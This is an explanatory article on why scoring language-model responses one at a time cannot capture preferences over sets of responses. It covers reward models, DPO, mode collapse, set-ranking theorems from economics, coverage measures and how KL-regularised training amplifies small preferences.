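# Preferences over sets of outputs and the limits of scoring responses one at a time

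## Responses, sets of responses, and how reward models score them

A preference over sets of outputs is a preference about several responses taken together, rather than about each one separately. Anyone who asks a language model for five names for a new café probably has such a preference. Suppose the best name the model can produce is The Daily Grind. The Daily Grind Café, Daily Grind Coffee, Your Daily Grind and The Daily Grind Coffee House are individually almost as good, but a list of all five is hardly better than the first name alone. If the owner dislikes the pun, or another café in town already uses it, none of the five will work. A more varied list would serve the owner better, even if its other four names were somewhat weaker than The Daily Grind.

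Most methods for turning a language model into an assistant cannot directly account for this. They use a reward, a number that represents how good a response is, and compute it for one response at a time. Suppose the five near copies score 2.0, 1.9, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8, and the five different names score 2.0, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.0. The copies total 9.4 and the different names 7.0, so picking the set with the higher total gives the worse set. Changing the scores does not solve the problem in general, because some ordinary preferences over sets provably cannot be represented by any sum of separate scores.

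A response is one complete output of the model to one prompt. If the model writes the five names as a single numbered list, the whole list is one response, and a person or program judging it can mark it down for repetition. Repetition goes unpenalized when the names come from five separate runs, either because an application draws five responses and displays them side by side or because the user presses the regenerate button four times. Each name then gets its own per-response reward, computed without using the others, and there is no set-level reward, which would be one number for the whole group.

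### How preference pairs become scores

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Later training, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method of the same name, usually shortened to RLHF, which became famous with ChatGPT. Developers first train the model to follow instructions by imitating good answers. They then collect people's comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the same steps for InstructGPT, a family of models that the company built from GPT-3.

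The comparisons take the form of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. The reward model that learns from them is usually a language model with a new last layer. Instead of probabilities for the next token, this layer produces a single number, r, from the network's internal state at the end of the response. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952:

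P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

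During training, the network scores the preferred and rejected responses separately, and the developers adjust it to reduce the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order affect the adjustment most. Although people judged the responses in pairs, the trained network is a function of one prompt and one response.

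Pairwise labels and the scores fitted to them leave out some information. A labeller who compares The Daily Grind with The Daily Grind Café can record which is a little better, but not that nobody would want both. The scores also don't show whether labellers disagree with each other or are individually unsure. If 60% of labellers always prefer a punning name and 40% always prefer a plain one, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 0.41 in favour of the pun. The difference would be the same if every labeller chose the pun six times in ten. OpenAI conceded that alignment to the average labeller may be the wrong aim in many cases. For example, it said that when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's preferences should count for more.

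### How a policy learns from the scores

Researchers call the language model in this last stage a policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training draws responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of those that score well. Pushed far enough, this also raises the probability of text that merely exploits the reward model's errors, since the reward model is, as Lambert stresses, only a proxy for what people want. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The policy is to maximise

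average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the policy itself produces. A response that the policy makes ten times as probable as the reference model does adds log 10, about 2.3, to the quantity being averaged. With the coefficient β at 0.1, it must bring in 0.23 points of extra reward to pay for that.

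The reward term is an average over single responses and does not compare one sample with another. The KL penalty depends on the whole distribution, so a policy that narrows to one café name usually incurs a larger penalty. But the penalty works by keeping the policy close to the reference model, so it preserves variety only to the extent that the reference model's responses were varied. How much of that variety remains depends on β.

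The best policy under this objective has a known formula, which direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses to avoid training a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward of a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a constant for each prompt. Developers substitute this expression for the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constants cancel, and train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

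The methods described above are only part of current practice. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates the single pipeline of imitation, reward model and reinforcement learning to 2022 and 2023. Open recipes in 2024 used DPO followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a sum is correct. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became central in 2025, and by 2026 recipes had split up among many specialist models. Flattery and style don't affect a correctness check, but in its usual form it still scores one response at a time.

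### Slates, repeated requests and whole populations

The café owner looks at a slate, a group of responses shown at the same time. A slate needs variety in the respects the owner might care about, and coverage, meaning at least one name of each kind the owner could want. Because the owner will use only one name, a weak fifth option does little harm, but a duplicate takes a place that a different name could have filled.

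A parent who asks a model for a bedtime story every evening sees one response at a time, and mostly wants to avoid hearing last week's plot again with new names. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) warn of a model that returns the same story arc however often the user asks. A rater who reads only one of the stories cannot notice the repetition. An application can put the earlier stories into the prompt and ask for something different. In a fresh conversation without those stories, the variety has to come from the randomness of the policy.

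A set can also consist of responses to many users, each of whom asks once. No single user can see the repetition, so the preference belongs to someone who looks at the whole set, such as a resident of a town with thirty cafés called the Daily Grind, or a social scientist who uses a model to imitate survey respondents. This preference is often about proportions. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play people whom someone is trying to persuade to donate money, and compared the amounts with what human participants gave. They also asked models to name a US state. Ordinary prompts repeatedly produced California and Texas, and the researchers used the frequency of each state's name in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, as their standard. Other standards are defensible too. A user who wants a fair draw would want each of the fifty states 2% of the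 time, and a pollster would want them in proportion to their populations.

Variety in one of these groups does not guarantee variety in another. If a policy gives every shop owner the same five excellent and quite different names, each owner sees a varied list, but the same few names recur across shops. If a story application assigned each family a genre at random and kept to it, stories would vary across families, but some children would hear only pirate stories. Sameness across different companies' models, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture or an artificial hivemind, also narrows what a population receives, and no single developer can fully fix it. Jain and colleagues consider only sameness within one model, partly because they expect that reducing it may also reduce sameness across models.

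For some requests variety would be a defect. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight kinds according to the differences that a user would find meaningful:

| Kind of request | Example | Variety wanted |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Many correct answers | Any one Spanish-speaking country | Other correct answers |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Other outcomes |
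| Problem with one solution | How many divisors 196 has | Other methods, same result |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Other approaches |
| Encyclopedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Other factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements, such as theme or form |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day present | Other views |

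In the encyclopedic row, a model pushed towards variety regardless of the kind of request could misstate historical events just to vary its responses. The die's outcomes should vary, and each face should also come up one time in six.

Jain and colleagues ran a small test of whether people agree on what counts as a meaningful difference between responses. In it, 22 annotators judged 105 pairs of responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o as "same" or "different". Half the annotators had the scheme's definition and half had only a general instruction, and the majority verdicts of the two halves correlated at 0.90. Among the annotators without the scheme, agreement was nearly complete on questions with verifiable answers but fell to 74% on creative writing, one of the areas where people most want different responses. The test left out mathematical problems because the annotators lacked the training to judge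 them.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse happens when a policy concentrates on a few responses even though many others are as good. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. The phrase comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator in which one network produces pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones. A collapsed generator produces only a few kinds of picture, even when the pictures it was trained on are varied.

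Janus (2022) borrowed the phrase "mode collapse" for language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A later review on the forum credited the post with making the phrase popular there. Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a model trained to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied almost identically each time that there is no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002 usually still favoured one number, though often a different one.

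Janus also tried to fix this by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token. At 1.4, little changed. At 1.9, the text became nonsense before it departed from the template. When Janus altered words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, the reply tended to drift back to nearly the same ending.

The post originally blamed RLHF, in both its title and its text, but OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus corrected the error later that month in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had already noted, in a footnote to its January announcement, that the InstructGPT models it offered to customers came from a "similar but slightly different" method. It then disclosed that this method, which it called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.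 RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. According to a commenter under the correction, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. If RLHF had narrowed some of those models, text-davinci-002 would have picked up the narrowness by imitating their outputs.

The correction did not affect two other cases in the original post, both of models optimised too hard against a reward. In the first, from OpenAI's work on summaries, the model wrote every summary to a single odd template, including misspellings. The second is an anecdote Janus got from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model rewarded for positive sentiment, whose stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

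In March 2023, Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the original work, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The post repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* confirms. The preference for 97 was gone. Over four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread). The post attributed these results to the KL penalty, which keeps an RLHF model close to its reference model and is generally absent from ordinary fine-tuning.

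One commenter was unpersuaded because they had found text-davinci-003 far more monotonous at poetry than its predecessor. They also objected to the measurement itself, since a model can have many likely options for each next word and still arrive at the wedding every time. The report about poetry is one user's impression, but the objection about measurement is sound. How evenly a model spreads probability over the next token is different from how much its whole responses vary, and only the variety among whole responses matters to the café owner. The post's author had tried to compare whole completions using embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), but gave up when similar completions came out far apart.

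By then, "mode collapse" was in wider use. Hamilton (2024) used it in the title of an academic paper, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*. Zhang and colleagues cite Janus and define it as a model's tendency to favour a narrow set of responses over all the plausible ones. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the website gwern.net, applies the phrase to the loss of variety after either RLHF or instruction tuning.

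## When a preference over sets can be built from separate scores

Scoring responses one at a time loses nothing when a set is worth exactly what its members are worth separately. A preference of this kind is additive: each response y has a number U(y), and for any two sets A and B,

A is at least as good as B exactly when Σ U(y) over A ≥ Σ U(y) over B.

A teacher who gives each of thirty pupils one exercise, and doesn't mind if some pupils get the same one, has an additive preference. A good exercise for one pupil is worth the same whatever the others receive.

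For this teacher, a set-level reward would add nothing to training. If a policy draws n responses independently, their average total reward is n times the average reward of one response, so the policy that is best for one response is also best for the set. In *Set Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues exclude such objectives from their framework for training on groups of responses, noting that an average of separate rewards reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, while the highest reward in the set does not.

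Responsiveness is a weaker condition than additivity. A preference over sets is responsive if swapping one member for another, with the rest of the set unchanged, improves the set exactly when the new member is better than the one it replaces. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001), a survey of the economics of set preferences, discusses the condition for college admissions, where a college with a fixed number of places must compare whole classes of students.

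Every additive preference is responsive, but some responsive preferences are not additive. Suppose a college ranks seven applicants from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest) and admits three. It compares classes by their middle student first, then by the strongest, and finally by the weakest. Replacing a student with a stronger applicant always improves the class, so the rule is responsive. The college prefers {1, 4, 5} to {1, 2, 7} because middle student 4 is stronger than 2, and {2, 6, 7} to {4, 5, 6} because 6 is stronger than 5. But the two preferred classes together contain the same applicants as the other two, so their combined total is the same however the applicants are scored, and the preferred class can't have the higher total in both comparisons.

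Even a condition that sounds much like additivity may not guarantee it. Suppose that adding the same members to two sets never changes which is better, and that no set is worse than the empty set. With four objects or fewer, adding up scores for the individual objects can always reproduce such a ranking. This can fail with five objects, as shown by a counterexample that Barberà and colleagues give from Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. In it, four preferences cancel out in the same way as the college's two.

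### Four names that no scores can fit

The café owner's wish for variety conflicts even with responsiveness. Take two names and a near copy of each:

- a: The Daily Grind
- a′: Daily Grind Coffee
- b: Harbour Coffee
- b′: Harbour Coffee House

All four are about equally good. The owner wants to see two different ideas, and so prefers {a, b} to {a, a′} and {a′, b′} to {b, b′}.

The sets in the first comparison both contain a and differ only in whether they also contain b or a′. If the preference were responsive, b would have to be better than a′. The sets in the second comparison both contain b′ and differ only in whether they also contain a′ or b, so a′ would have to be better than b, which contradicts the first requirement. Adding up separate scores leads to the same contradiction, because it requires both U(b) > U(a′) and U(a′) > U(b).

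The proof doesn't depend on addition, so it also rules out averages, products of positive scores, the lowest score, the highest score, and any other rule under which raising one member's score never lowers the value of the set. Under any such rule, if b scored no higher than a′, replacing a′ with b could not improve {a, a′}. A larger reward model or more labels would not help, because the argument covers every possible assignment of numbers to single responses.

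If a developer gives Daily Grind Coffee a low score because it duplicates The Daily Grind, {a, a′} scores lower as intended, but so does {a′, b′}, where Daily Grind Coffee duplicates nothing. Separate scores can't represent a preference for sameness either. Someone who wants two matching names prefers {a, a′} to {a, b} and {b, b′} to {a′, b′}, which would require a′ to score both above and below b.

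The contradiction arises only if the owner has both preferences. If the Harbour names were much worse, the owner might prefer two Daily Grinds to one of each, and separate scores could represent that. Separate numbers can also represent both preferences if a pair is worth the distance between its two numbers. If the two names of one kind get 1 and 1.1, and the two of the other kind get 2 and 2.1, the mixed pairs are worth the most. But the numbers then show which kind each name is, and a higher number no longer means a better name.

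### What comparisons of single responses leave open

Scores for single items may also contain too little information to determine a preference over sets. Two café owners might both rank a above a′, a′ above b, and b above b′. One wants a fallback in case another café has taken the name, so picks {a, b}. The other has settled on the Daily Grind idea and wants to compare wordings, so picks {a, a′}. Yet they would give the same answers to all six comparisons of single names. In the lecture slides *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Endriss (2011) asks what a ranking of items implies about sets of them, and answers "in general, nothing". Assuming responsiveness settles some comparisons between sets, but not whether the best and worst of four items together are preferred to the middle two.

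A reward model learns from how often people choose each response, which gives it somewhat more information than a ranking but still not enough to determine their preferences over sets. Suppose two groups of labellers rank three names, a, b and c. In the first group, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the labellers rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pair of names splits the labellers 50:50 in both groups, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three names the same score both times. But in the first group, any two names include the favourite of two thirds of the labellers, while in the second, a and c include everyone's favourite and a and b include the favourite of only half. To tell the groups apart, a developer would have to record which labels came from the same person, or ask labellers about sets.

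desJardins and Wagstaff (2005), in *DD-PREF*, designed a language in which users can state the missing part of the preference. For each feature of the objects, such as the share of an image that shows rock, the user gives the values they like (depth), how evenly the chosen objects should spread over the range (diversity), and how much the feature matters. A set's value is then

(1 − α) · depth + α · match with the desired diversity,

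where depth is an average of separate scores and α sets the weight on diversity. (The printed formula adds the squared gap between desired and actual diversity, which must be a slip, since a larger gap is a worse match.) The desired diversity can be low. One of the test tasks was to choose blocks for a uniform tower, which should be alike in colour and shape.

They also tried the language on 100 pictures taken by a Mars rover during a field test on Earth. Two users each chose their best 20, and a program tried to recover those choices from the five pictures each user had ranked highest in an earlier exercise. The program did best for one user with α at 0.9 and for the other with α at 0, which amounts to scoring each picture separately. This is weak evidence that people differ in how much variety they want, because there were only two users, they also liked different pictures, and the program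 never recovered more than 8 of the 20 on average, against 4 by chance. The program also gave its own selections slightly higher values than the users' selections. desJardins and Wagstaff suggest that the users may have been inconsistent or that the features left out something they cared about.

### Who picks from the set

The value of a set also depends on how it will be used. Suppose response x is better than response y, and compare {x} with {x, y}. Barberà and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the user gets one member at random, adding y makes the set worse, because the user might get y. If the user chooses one member, adding y does no harm, and it helps if the user's taste might change or x might become unavailable. If the user gets both, adding y helps if y is worth having and hurts otherwise.

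All three situations occur with language models. A single request gets one response drawn at random, and average reward is a sensible measure of the value of that draw. The café owner picks from a slate, and the parent who asks for bedtime stories receives all of them. A policy that sometimes produces y as well as x therefore looks worse in the first situation, even though x and y together may make the better slate.

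Many conflicts between axioms come from this difference. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and one of its members later. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, so adding an option never hurts. Work on draws by chance often assumes dominance instead, which means that adding something worse than every current member makes the set worse, and adding something better than all of them makes it better. The two rules can't both hold in the same situation because they contradict each other when the added option is worse than every current member.

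Axioms can also conflict within one situation. Strict independence is the rule that if set A is better than set B, it remains better after the same new member joins both. Suppose x₁ is better than x₂ and x₂ is better than x₃. By dominance, {x₁} beats {x₁, x₂}, so by strict independence {x₁, x₃} beats {x₁, x₂, x₃}. But dominance also ranks {x₂, x₃} above {x₃}, and adding x₁ to both means that {x₁, x₂, x₃} beats {x₁, x₃}. Kannai and Peleg proved that with six or more outcomes, dominance contradicts even a milder rule, which requires only that the new member not reverse the preference. Their theorem applies to complete and consistent rankings of sets when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. It doesn't count against average reward, because a policy gives each response a probability.

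When the user picks, rules about freedom of choice can also fail by counting near copies as full options. Pattanaik and Xu assumed that all sets with one option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more than one, and that adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they compare. They proved that the only ranking satisfying all three counts the options, so five versions of The Daily Grind offer as much choice as five different names. If a′ is a near copy of a, the first assumption makes {a′} and {b} equal, and adding a to both then makes {a, a′} equal to {a, b}. Pattanaik and Xu thought the counting rule naive. Amartya Sen objected to the first assumption, because being allowed only to walk home is better than being allowed only to hop there on one leg.

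Jones and Sugden tried to count only significant options, meaning those that some reasonable person would choose from the set. If adding a significant option always increases freedom and adding any other option never changes it, these two rules also conflict with treating all single options as equal. Suppose every reasonable person prefers x to y. Then {x, y} is better than {y}, {y} is equal to {x}, and {x} is equal to {x, y}, which would make {x, y} better than itself. For a slate of responses, the sensible assumption to drop is that all single options are equal, since users care which one they get.

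### Coverage, the best member and diminishing returns

Kreps's approach leads to a formula for the value of a slate. If the user takes one response and its value u(y) is known in advance, the set is worth only as much as its best member:

f(S) = max of u(y) over y in S

By this measure {a, a′} and {a, b} are equally good whenever a is the best name. Variety becomes valuable when nobody knows which name the user will like:

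f(S) = Σ p(t) · max of u(y, t) over y in S

Here t is a possible taste, p(t) is its probability, and u(y, t) is the value of response y to someone with that taste. If many users see the same slate, p(t) can instead be the share of users with taste t.

Kreps proved that this formula fits every ranking of sets that meets two conditions. The first is that adding members never makes a set worse, and the second is that if adding B doesn't improve A, it still doesn't after A has gained other members. The tastes in the formula need not be the person's real ones, because different collections of tastes can fit the same ranking. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) widens the range of options that the person ranks, which makes the set of possible future tastes essentially unique. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer fewer options.

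Coverage is the total value of the attributes found somewhere in the set:

f(S) = Σ w(k) · [1 if some member of S has attribute k, otherwise 0]

Nehring and Puppe (2002) developed this measure for species in *A Theory of Diversity*. The measure is a special case of Kreps's formula in which each attribute has a corresponding taste, which assigns a value of 1 to any response with that attribute.

Nehring and Puppe call it natural to start instead with how much each pair of members differs. But pairwise differences don't always give enough information about the whole set. Suppose three responses raise points {p, q}, {q, r} and {p, r}, and three others raise {s, p}, {s, q} and {s, r}. In both groups, any two responses share one point and together raise three. But the first group raises three points in total, while the second raises four.

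The four café names show how the measures differ. Suppose 60% of owners like puns and 40% like plain names. The pun lovers value the puns a and a′ at 10 and 9, and each plain name at 3. The others value the plain names b and b′ at 8 and 7, and each pun at 2. The average scores are then 6.8 for a, 6.2 for a′, 5.0 for b and 4.6 for b′. On coverage, a set scores 0.6 for including a pun and 0.4 for including a plain name.

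| Set | Sum of average scores | Best member, averaged over owners | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, a′} | 13.0 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| {a, b} | 11.8 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| {a′, b′} | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| {b, b′} | 9.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sum ranks the two Daily Grinds above the mixed pairs. The other two measures rank the mixed pairs higher, which matches the preferences that separate scores could not represent. Coverage doesn't measure quality within each kind, so it gives {a, b} and {a′, b′} the same score.

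Both of these measures have diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. Whenever S is contained in T, and y is in neither,

f(S with y added) − f(S) ≥ f(T with y added) − f(T)

In the best-member column, Harbour Coffee adds 5.0 to an empty slate, 2.4 to a slate that contains The Daily Grind, and 0.4 to a slate that contains both The Daily Grind and Harbour Coffee House.

Some sets have increasing returns instead. Wagstaff, desJardins and Eaton (2010), in *Modeling and Learning User Preferences Over Sets*, give the example of two songs by Queen, "We Will Rock You" and "We Are the Champions". Each loses much of its value without the other, because people nearly always play them together.

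A person's ranking of sets cannot establish that their preferences have diminishing returns. Kreps's formula always produces diminishing returns when its values are not negative, and it fits any ranking without ties in which larger sets are always better, including the ranking of someone who wants both Queen songs. Diminishing returns are a property of the numbers f assigns to sets, so they are meaningful only when those numbers measure something, such as the share of users who find something they want.

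### Choosing a set one member at a time

Trying every possible set to find the best one quickly becomes impractical. A greedy method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the response that increases the set's value most. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, under certain conditions, the resulting set is worth at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as much as the best set of the same size.

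The conditions are that an empty set is worth 0, that adding a response never lowers the value, that returns diminish, that the only limit is on the number of responses, and that the method can calculate each gain exactly. Let f give the value of a set, let O be the best set of k responses, and let S be the set chosen so far. Adding all of O to S would bring the value to at least f(O). Because returns diminish, the members of O together add no more to S than the sum of what each would add alone. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap between f(S) and f(O), and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of f(O), which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

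Greedy selection can still miss the best set. Suppose a user wants two pieces of advice that together cover six considerations. One response covers considerations 1, 2, 4 and 5, another covers 1, 2 and 3, and a third covers 4, 5 and 6. The greedy method picks the first response because it covers the most. Adding either of the others brings the total to only five, while the second and third together cover all six.

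DD-PREF doesn't meet the conditions for the guarantee. Its diversity measure gives any two objects the maximum score, and adding a third can lower that score by making the spread uneven. desJardins and Wagstaff still got values close to the optimum when they ran a greedy search from every possible starting object. They could compare these values with an exhaustive search only for sets of two to four blocks chosen from 50 artificial ones. Search and recommendation systems use related methods, including determinantal point processes, which give sets of similar items a low probability.

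A greedy method can only choose among the responses it is given. If a policy produces twenty versions of The Daily Grind, even the best five make a poor slate.

### Scoring the whole list, or each item after the others

A developer can avoid the four-name contradiction by having the model write all the names as one list and treating that list as a single response. Labellers then compare lists, and the Bradley-Terry model works as before. This works because giving each possible set its own score can represent any complete and consistent ranking of a finite collection of sets.

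The difficulty is the number of sets. A hundred candidate names can form 75,287,520 different sets of five, which gives about 2.8 quadrillion pairs of sets to compare, against 4,950 pairs of single names. A reward model can generalise from a labelled sample, but it has to learn from the labels how names interact as well as how good each one is. Each comparison also takes more work, because the labeller reads ten names instead of two. Wagstaff and colleagues thought it unlikely that users would supply even a modest number of comparisons between sets. Their program instead learns from examples of sets that the user likes.

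Assumptions about the preference can reduce the amount of data needed. Zhang and Chomicki, in *Profiling Sets for Preference Querying*, describe each set by a few numerical features and treat that description as a single object. The method can't distinguish two sets with the same features, so it works only if the features include what the user cares about. Another compromise is to give each name a score and subtract a penalty for each pair of similar names. This takes 5,050 numbers for 100 names and can represent the café owner's preferences, but it can't distinguish the two groups of responses that raised different numbers of points even though they matched pair by pair.

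Alternatively, the reward model can score each item given those already chosen. The score for a name is its gain, the amount it adds to the value of the set of names before it. These gains add up to the value of the whole set, so again nothing is lost. In the café example, The Daily Grind adds 6.8 and Harbour Coffee then adds 2.4, for a total of 9.2. In the other order, Harbour Coffee adds 5.0 and The Daily Grind then adds 4.2, which gives the same total. A model that learns the gains from data may give the same five names different totals in different orders, because nothing built into it forces the totals to match.

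Selection takes much less computation when responses are scored by gains. A greedy choice of five from 100 names needs only 490 scores (100 for the first place, 99 for the second, and so on). The training data must still cover many combinations of earlier names, since the right score for Harbour Coffee depends on what is already on the list. The marginal contribution of a response to a finished set, which is closely related to its gain, can also serve as a training signal.

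Both methods require the scorer to see the other responses. If the five names come from five separate runs, a developer has to collect them before scoring. Hamid and colleagues do this by forming groups from the responses sampled for each prompt. Sixteen responses can form 1,820 different groups of four, so the researchers suggest using a random selection of the groups when scoring is expensive.

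The four-name contradiction also arises across a whole town, with lists of names in place of single names. Suppose a and a′ are nearly identical lists for two different café owners, and b and b′ are another such pair. A town council that wants its cafés to have different names would prefer {a, b} to {a, a′} and {a′, b′} to {b, b′}, but no method of scoring lists one at a time can represent both preferences.

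## What maximising average reward does to the spread of responses

Suppose a policy suggests The Daily Grind to the café owner with probability p and Harbour Coffee otherwise. Across owners who like puns and owners who don't, the names scored an average of 6.8 and 5.0 respectively. The policy's average reward is therefore 6.8p + 5.0(1 − p), or 5.0 + 1.8p, which is highest when p is 1. The policy with the highest average reward never suggests Harbour Coffee, although a slate with both names was worth more to the owners than any other pair.

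For any number of responses, the average reward is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y)

The rewards are fixed numbers, so J is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from one response to another changes J by the same amount, however common either response already is. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response does at least as well as any mixture. If several responses tie for the top score, spreading probability among them gives the same J as always giving one of them.

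### A reward for two different responses

Now suppose a program draws two names independently and gives a reward of 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The policy can produce The Daily Grind and then Harbour Coffee, or the reverse, and each order has probability p(1 − p). The average reward is

2p(1 − p)

This is 0 when the policy always gives the same name, which is now the worst policy. It rises to 0.18 when p is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5.

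A set-level reward can take quality into account as well. If a pair is worth its best member to each owner, two copies of The Daily Grind are worth 6.8, two copies of Harbour Coffee 5.0, and one of each 9.2. Two independent draws are then worth, on average,

6.8p² + 5.0(1 − p)² + 9.2 · 2p(1 − p)

This is highest, at 7.7, when p is about 0.64. The policy still produces the more popular name more often, but it keeps both.

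The 7.7 is well short of 9.2 because independent draws often repeat. Even at p = 0.5, two draws give the same name half the time. With five equally likely kinds of name, five draws contain 3.4 kinds on average and all five kinds only 4% of the time. A policy can include both names every time if it writes them in one response.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

When developers subtract a KL penalty, the objective is no longer linear, and its best policy is usually a mixture. To find it, define a new distribution

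G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this, as DPO does, gives r(y) = β log(G(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of the reward, the reference model's terms cancel, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ G)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is G itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training on this objective amounts to matching G, so a developer can ask whether G is varied before worrying about how well the training works.

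Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it cancels when two responses are compared:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

Under the best policy, π*, the odds between two responses are their odds under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards.

### How small preferences become near certainties

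Suppose the reference model gives a punning name and a plain one equally often, and 60% of people prefer the pun. As before, the fitted reward difference is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the best policy's odds of giving the pun are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the pun 98.3% of the time.

The penalty has so little effect here because collapsing to one response increases it only slightly. Moving from an even split to the pun alone raises the average reward by 0.20 and the penalty by 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07. Even a policy that always gives a response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model incurs a penalty of only 1.4 points.

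Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general result for two responses. If a share p of raters prefers a response, its probability under the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the result covers both. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. With an even reference model, the formula gives the first response these probabilities:

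| People who prefer the first response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.2% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two responses when a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences. They also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the four options equal probability, the trained model would choose a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

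They argue that the same process removes harmless variety, such as the choice between two synonyms that readers like equally. The table only partly supports this, because an exact tie stays a tie and a 51% preference becomes lopsided only near the bottom of their range. But errors in the reward model have the same effect as real preferences, so scoring one synonym 0.04 too high shifts the policy as much as a real 51:49 preference would.

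These numbers also depend on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, and a reward difference of 0.1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Some early RLHF systems adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now mostly use a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term.

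### Responses with equal rewards

Reinforcement learning with a correctness check typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0. The exponential factor is then 1 for any two correct answers, so the odds between them are the same as under the reference model.

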